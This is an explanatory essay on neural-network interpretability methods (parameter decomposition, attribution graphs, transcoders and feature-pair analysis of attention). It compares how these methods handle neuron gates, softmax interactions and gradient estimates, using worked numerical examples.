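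In the discussion of *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, the critic said that GPT-2's neuron layers recognize familiar pairs of consecutive words, and asked whether SPD should learn one input-matrix component per pair. The developer initially thought it should. A rank-one component for "New York" would read both words along a single direction, so either word alone would produce part of the reading. A gate is needed to turn this into a response only to the pair. A selector could correctly pick the component on "New York" and not on "New shoes" without explaining how the gate separates them.

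The target model's GELU neurons have no sharp threshold, so subcomponents interact even without a bias. If A and B each add 1 to a neuron's input, GELU outputs 0.84 with either one alone and 1.95 with both, 0.27 more than the sum of the separate outputs. Softmax also makes effects non-additive, as with the two overlapping keys for "it" in the section on queries and keys.

In the bracket example, Bushnaq and colleagues ablated two neuron-layer subcomponents separately and together. The probability of ">" started at 0.547 and fell to 0.158 when they ablated one, 0.243 when they ablated the other, and 0.046 when they ablated both. Adding the two separate drops would predict a negative probability for the joint ablation.

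The effects nearly add up when measured in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which undo most of the final softmax. Adding the separate effects on that scale predicts a probability of about 0.048 when both subcomponents are ablated. Most of the apparent interaction between these two subcomponents therefore comes from the softmax at the model's output. But predicting the joint effect from the separate ones still requires knowing about that softmax.

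### Attribution graphs and computational graphs

The gradient-based influence estimates from the bracket example are the edges of a graph whose nodes are the selected subcomponents. When calculating an edge, Bushnaq and colleagues block the gradient at all other subcomponents, so that the edge measures only direct influence.

They call this an attribution graph and distinguish it from a computational graph, which one could run to compute the model's output. An attribution graph records how strongly the parts influenced each other on one input but not the functions that connect them, so nobody could run it without the original model.

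On (1, 1), the gates of the "sum" and "and" neurons are both open, and A and B each have an attribution of 1 to either neuron's output. These attributions predict that the output would drop by 2 if a and b both changed to 0. That is correct for the "sum" neuron, but the "and" neuron's output would fall only from 1 to 0. Like one row in the first section's table of effective maps, the graph is valid while the gates stay as they are.

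Bushnaq and colleagues accept that their explanations are incomplete for this reason. They expect the links into query, key and value matrices, and into the input matrices of neuron layers, to be easy to fill in, because these matrices receive a sum of what earlier subcomponents wrote, rescaled by a normalization step. Links into the output matrices of attention and neuron layers are harder, because a softmax or GELU comes between those matrices and the preceding subcomponents.

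Gradients can also give a poor estimate of the influence itself, which is one reason *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* stopped using them to select components. VPD uses them again to weight the edges. A subcomponent can therefore be in the graph because ablation showed that it mattered, yet have edge weights so small that it looks negligible.

The saturated attention head in the section on APD was an extreme case. For any score s in that example, the gradient estimate is that deleting the component lowers the first position's attention share, p, by s × p(1 − p). The actual drop is p − 0.5.

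| Score | Attention share | Estimated drop | Actual drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.210 | 0.381 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.071 | 0.482 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.003 | 0.500 |

The estimates rank the most influential key last. Gradients can also overestimate a key's effect. If the key adds 4 to a score that something else has lowered by 4, the attention share is 0.5. The estimated drop is then 1.0, twice the attention there is to lose, while the actual drop is 0.48.

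The commenter who raised saturation in the discussion of *Attribution-based parameter decomposition* didn't know how often it occurs in current language models, and thought a lot of interpretability work was possible where the linear approximation holds. In VPD's target model, the strongest previous-token head puts about 60 percent of its attention on the previous token on average. This is well short of saturation, although the head could still saturate in individual cases.

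### Interactions at neurons

In the worst case, every subcomponent that writes to a neuron layer would interact with every other, and nobody could analyze them separately. Bushnaq and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect fewer interactions. Suppose one layer contains a circuit that looks up the Eiffel Tower's city and another that does arithmetic on months. If they interacted at shared neurons, each could cause errors in the other, so training should discourage this.

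The researchers still expect subcomponents with related functions, such as closing brackets, to interact with each other, and almost-always-active subcomponents to interact with nearly everything else. They also speculate that VPD's training favours simple interactions, because it is hard to make many subcomponents ablatable if they all interact.

To investigate, they defined a measure for pairs of subcomponents in a neuron layer's input matrix:

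I(c, c′) = (Σᵢ |Uᵢc| |Uᵢc′| / Σᵢ Uᵢc²) × (Σₜ h_c h_c′ / Σₜ h_c²).

Here i indexes neurons, t indexes token positions, and h is the size of a subcomponent's activation multiplied by its importance. The first factor is high if c and c′ write strongly to the same neurons. The second is high if both are important and strongly active at the same positions. Each subcomponent's interaction with itself is 1.

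Suppose c writes 2 to one neuron, while c′ writes 1 to that neuron and 1 to another. Suppose also that h = 1 for c at 100 positions and for c′ at 20, and that 10 of these positions are shared. Then I(c, c′) is 2/4 × 10/100 = 0.05, while I(c′, c) is 2/2 × 10/20 = 0.5. The researchers intended this asymmetry, because a subcomponent that contributes a lot to a neuron's input can control how the neuron responds to a small contribution, but a subcomponent that contributes little is much less likely to control the response to a large one.

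In layer 0, most values were far below 1. Many of the large ones were between subcomponents that the clustering algorithm had grouped together, or involved a few subcomponents that interacted with almost all the others. This roughly matches the theoretical prediction.

Layer 1 had especially many interactions, which the researchers take as a further sign that its decomposition may be "somewhat pathological". Layer 1 is also where they analyzed attention in most detail. Their ablations of the previous-token pair are direct evidence that doesn't depend on the neuron layer's decomposition, but repeating the analysis elsewhere would be useful.

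Bushnaq and colleagues call the measure crude and say it doesn't capture how much an interaction affects the output. It also doesn't account for the gate. On the input (1, 1), A and B have an interaction of 1 in both the "and" neuron and the "sum" neuron, although in the "sum" neuron they simply add for all positive inputs.

A more serious problem is that the measure covers only positions where both subcomponents are important. In the closed-gate neuron from the section on SPD, B had importance 0, so its interaction with A would count as 0. Yet A is important only because, without A, B would open the gate. Low values of the measure are therefore weak evidence that gates are easy to explain.

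### Short lists of weights and short explanations

APD and VPD both assume that a good explanation is a short one. Bushnaq and colleagues want a short description of the computation, but they shorten the description of the weights used on an input, which they acknowledge is "merely a proxy measure" for that goal.

Pairs of subcomponents can implement functions of very different complexity. Suppose one rank-one subcomponent sends a number x to four ReLU neurons with biases 0, −1, −2 and −3, and another combines their outputs with weights 1, −2, 2 and −2. As x goes from 0 to 4, the result twice rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. If all the biases are 0 and all the output weights are ¼, the result for positive x is just x. VPD would list two rank-one subcomponents in both cases, and they could be important equally often.

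The proxy can also make something simple look complicated. An identity matrix with 768 dimensions needs 768 rank-one subcomponents on a typical input, but "copy the input" describes it completely. The researchers say they have no reason to believe their constraints on rank and frequency are the best choice. They consider finding a general measure of a subcomponent's computational simplicity an open problem.

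One of APD's developers raised a version of this problem in the discussion under *Attribution-based parameter decomposition*. He imagined Bob calculating attributions and sending them to Alice, and asked what she would do with them. He thought she must want to do more than run the network with fewer components, but he didn't yet know what. To understand the computation, Alice would also need Bob to send a description of how the components combine.

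### Transcoder circuits with fixed attention

Activation-based methods explain gates more clearly, at least within a replacement for the original model. Each transcoder feature has its own gate, which opens when a weighted sum of the incoming activations is high enough. One can read off how much each earlier feature contributes to that sum.

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) combines transcoders with the attention layers' OV circuits to build a graph that is exactly linear on a given input. This is an advantage over VPD, whose edges through GELU neurons are only estimates.

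However, the graph is linear only because it holds the attention patterns fixed, as in the thought experiment by Elhage and colleagues. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that replacement models built from cross-layer transcoders also freeze the normalization factors, and that they do not explain why attention heads attend where they do.

The gates also belong to the transcoder, and the original neurons may have no matching thresholds. However, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that many transcoder features are essentially single neurons, and the gates of those features roughly match gates in the original model.

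The other features in the dictionary didn't help explain the model's behaviour on individual inputs, and they were less likely to reappear when the researchers retrained the transcoder with a different random seed. Keeping only the most active neurons, around 64 at a time, gave comparably coherent features. The paper therefore questions whether transcoders can separate computations that share neurons within a layer, which is one of the main reasons for using them.

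### Explaining attention by pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues say that fixed attention patterns made their group's earlier graphs useless for many prompts. In one example, the prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph showed that information came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended there.

Their method uses sparse autoencoders to write the activations at each position as a sum of features, a bias and an error. Multiplying out the attention score gives a sum over pairs of features, with terms of the form

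z_a z_b (d_aᵀ W_QᵀW_K d_b),

where d_a and d_b are the features' directions, and z_a and z_b are their strengths at the query and key positions. There are further terms for the bias and error. VPD's formula splits the weights and keeps the activations whole. This one splits the activations and keeps the weights whole.

Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to an edge. They draw edges only between features in adjacent layers, because the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers between features, which makes the calculation impractical for distant ones. With ten heads per layer and the option of skipping each layer, five layers allow 11⁵, or about 161,000, routes.

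One of their examples asks whether the colour of a banana is yellow. Claude answers "Yes", or "No" if the prompt says "red" instead. The researchers had expected the model to work out a banana's colour and then compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of this. In both prompts, the answer depends on fairly similar features at "banana", but different heads carry them. "Concordance" heads attend to "banana" when the colour fits, and "discordance" heads attend to it when the colour doesn't.

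The feature pairs explain the switch. Pairing yellow with banana raises the concordance heads' scores and lowers the discordance heads' scores, while pairing red with banana does the opposite. When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in these heads' queries, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The comparison happens in the attention pattern, so a graph that took the pattern as given would leave out the decisive step.

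The "Aunt Sally" example also supports the method. When the researchers removed features for names of aunts and uncles from the keys of selected heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This required intervening on roughly 3 to 10 percent of all heads. Fewer than half as many were enough when the researchers froze the attention of the remaining heads, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

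The method explains attention scores better than attention patterns, since softmax makes the attention to each position depend on the scores of all the others. A head may attend to one word mainly because a negative feature pair lowers the score of another. Kamath and colleagues can find such pairs by inspection but have no automatic way to identify the important ones.

Error terms cause other gaps. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the researchers found heads that attend to the option marked by "correct answer" features. They couldn't fully trace where those features came from, because error terms obscured the inputs from other positions.

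Using sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders also makes the edges through neuron layers nonlinear, so they may hold only for the prompt under study. Kamath and colleagues therefore explain less about gates than the earlier graphs did, though they explain more about attention.

### What each account assumes

| | VPD | Transcoders with fixed attention | Feature pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it selects on an input | Pieces of the weights | Features | Features |
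| Neuron gates | Shows which weights matter, estimates their influence | Exact for the transcoder's gates | Estimates influence |
| Attention scores | Pairs of weight pieces | Not explained | Pairs of features |
| What it leaves over | Dead subcomponents and the remainder | Reconstruction error | Reconstruction error |

In *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Sharkey described the difference as one between finding the variables in a computation and finding the computation itself. He gave the example of a cat-recognition network whose activations may vary with the cat's position, even if nothing later in the network uses that variation. A method that looks only for patterns in activations could then report two variables where the network has one.

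This is a good objection to treating every feature as part of a mechanism. It is weaker against Kamath and colleagues, whose interventions changed the model's answers, showing that it uses those features. VPD doesn't fully identify the computation either, since its developers say they have yet to describe how subcomponents interact at nonlinearities.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that parameter decomposition requires fewer assumptions than competing methods. Any combination of VPD's components is a possible set of weights for the original architecture, whereas a transcoder can compute functions that the original layer can't represent. But Bushnaq and colleagues still assume that a network uses different mechanisms on different inputs. Selection helps little where the same mechanisms are used on every input, as with the output matrix in SPD's toy network.

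The evidence also differs in scale. Kamath and colleagues worked on a commercial language model, while VPD's results on attention come from its small four-layer target model.

Both kinds of attribution graph describe one input at a time. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, argue that a central obstacle to explaining a model's behaviour more broadly is interference weights, which are connections that arise because unrelated features share the same dimensions. They studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid these weights. On a single input, most of the unrelated features are inactive, so their connections have no effect. An account of all inputs has to separate these connections from the useful ones.

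*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) tries to describe attention with rules that apply across inputs. A rule might be that one feature followed later by another makes a particular output feature more or less likely. Unlike the edges of an attribution graph, such a rule can be used to make predictions about new texts. But the method needs features from before and after the attention layer, so any mistakes in those features carry over to the rules.

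Another option is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to fewer positions. In one example, five heads in the retrained model accounted for 80 percent of the attribution, compared with more than forty in the ordinary model. On average, accounting for 90 percent of it took 16.1 times fewer connections between positions. The resulting circuits are easier to read, but they belong to the retrained model, and the original may do the same task differently.
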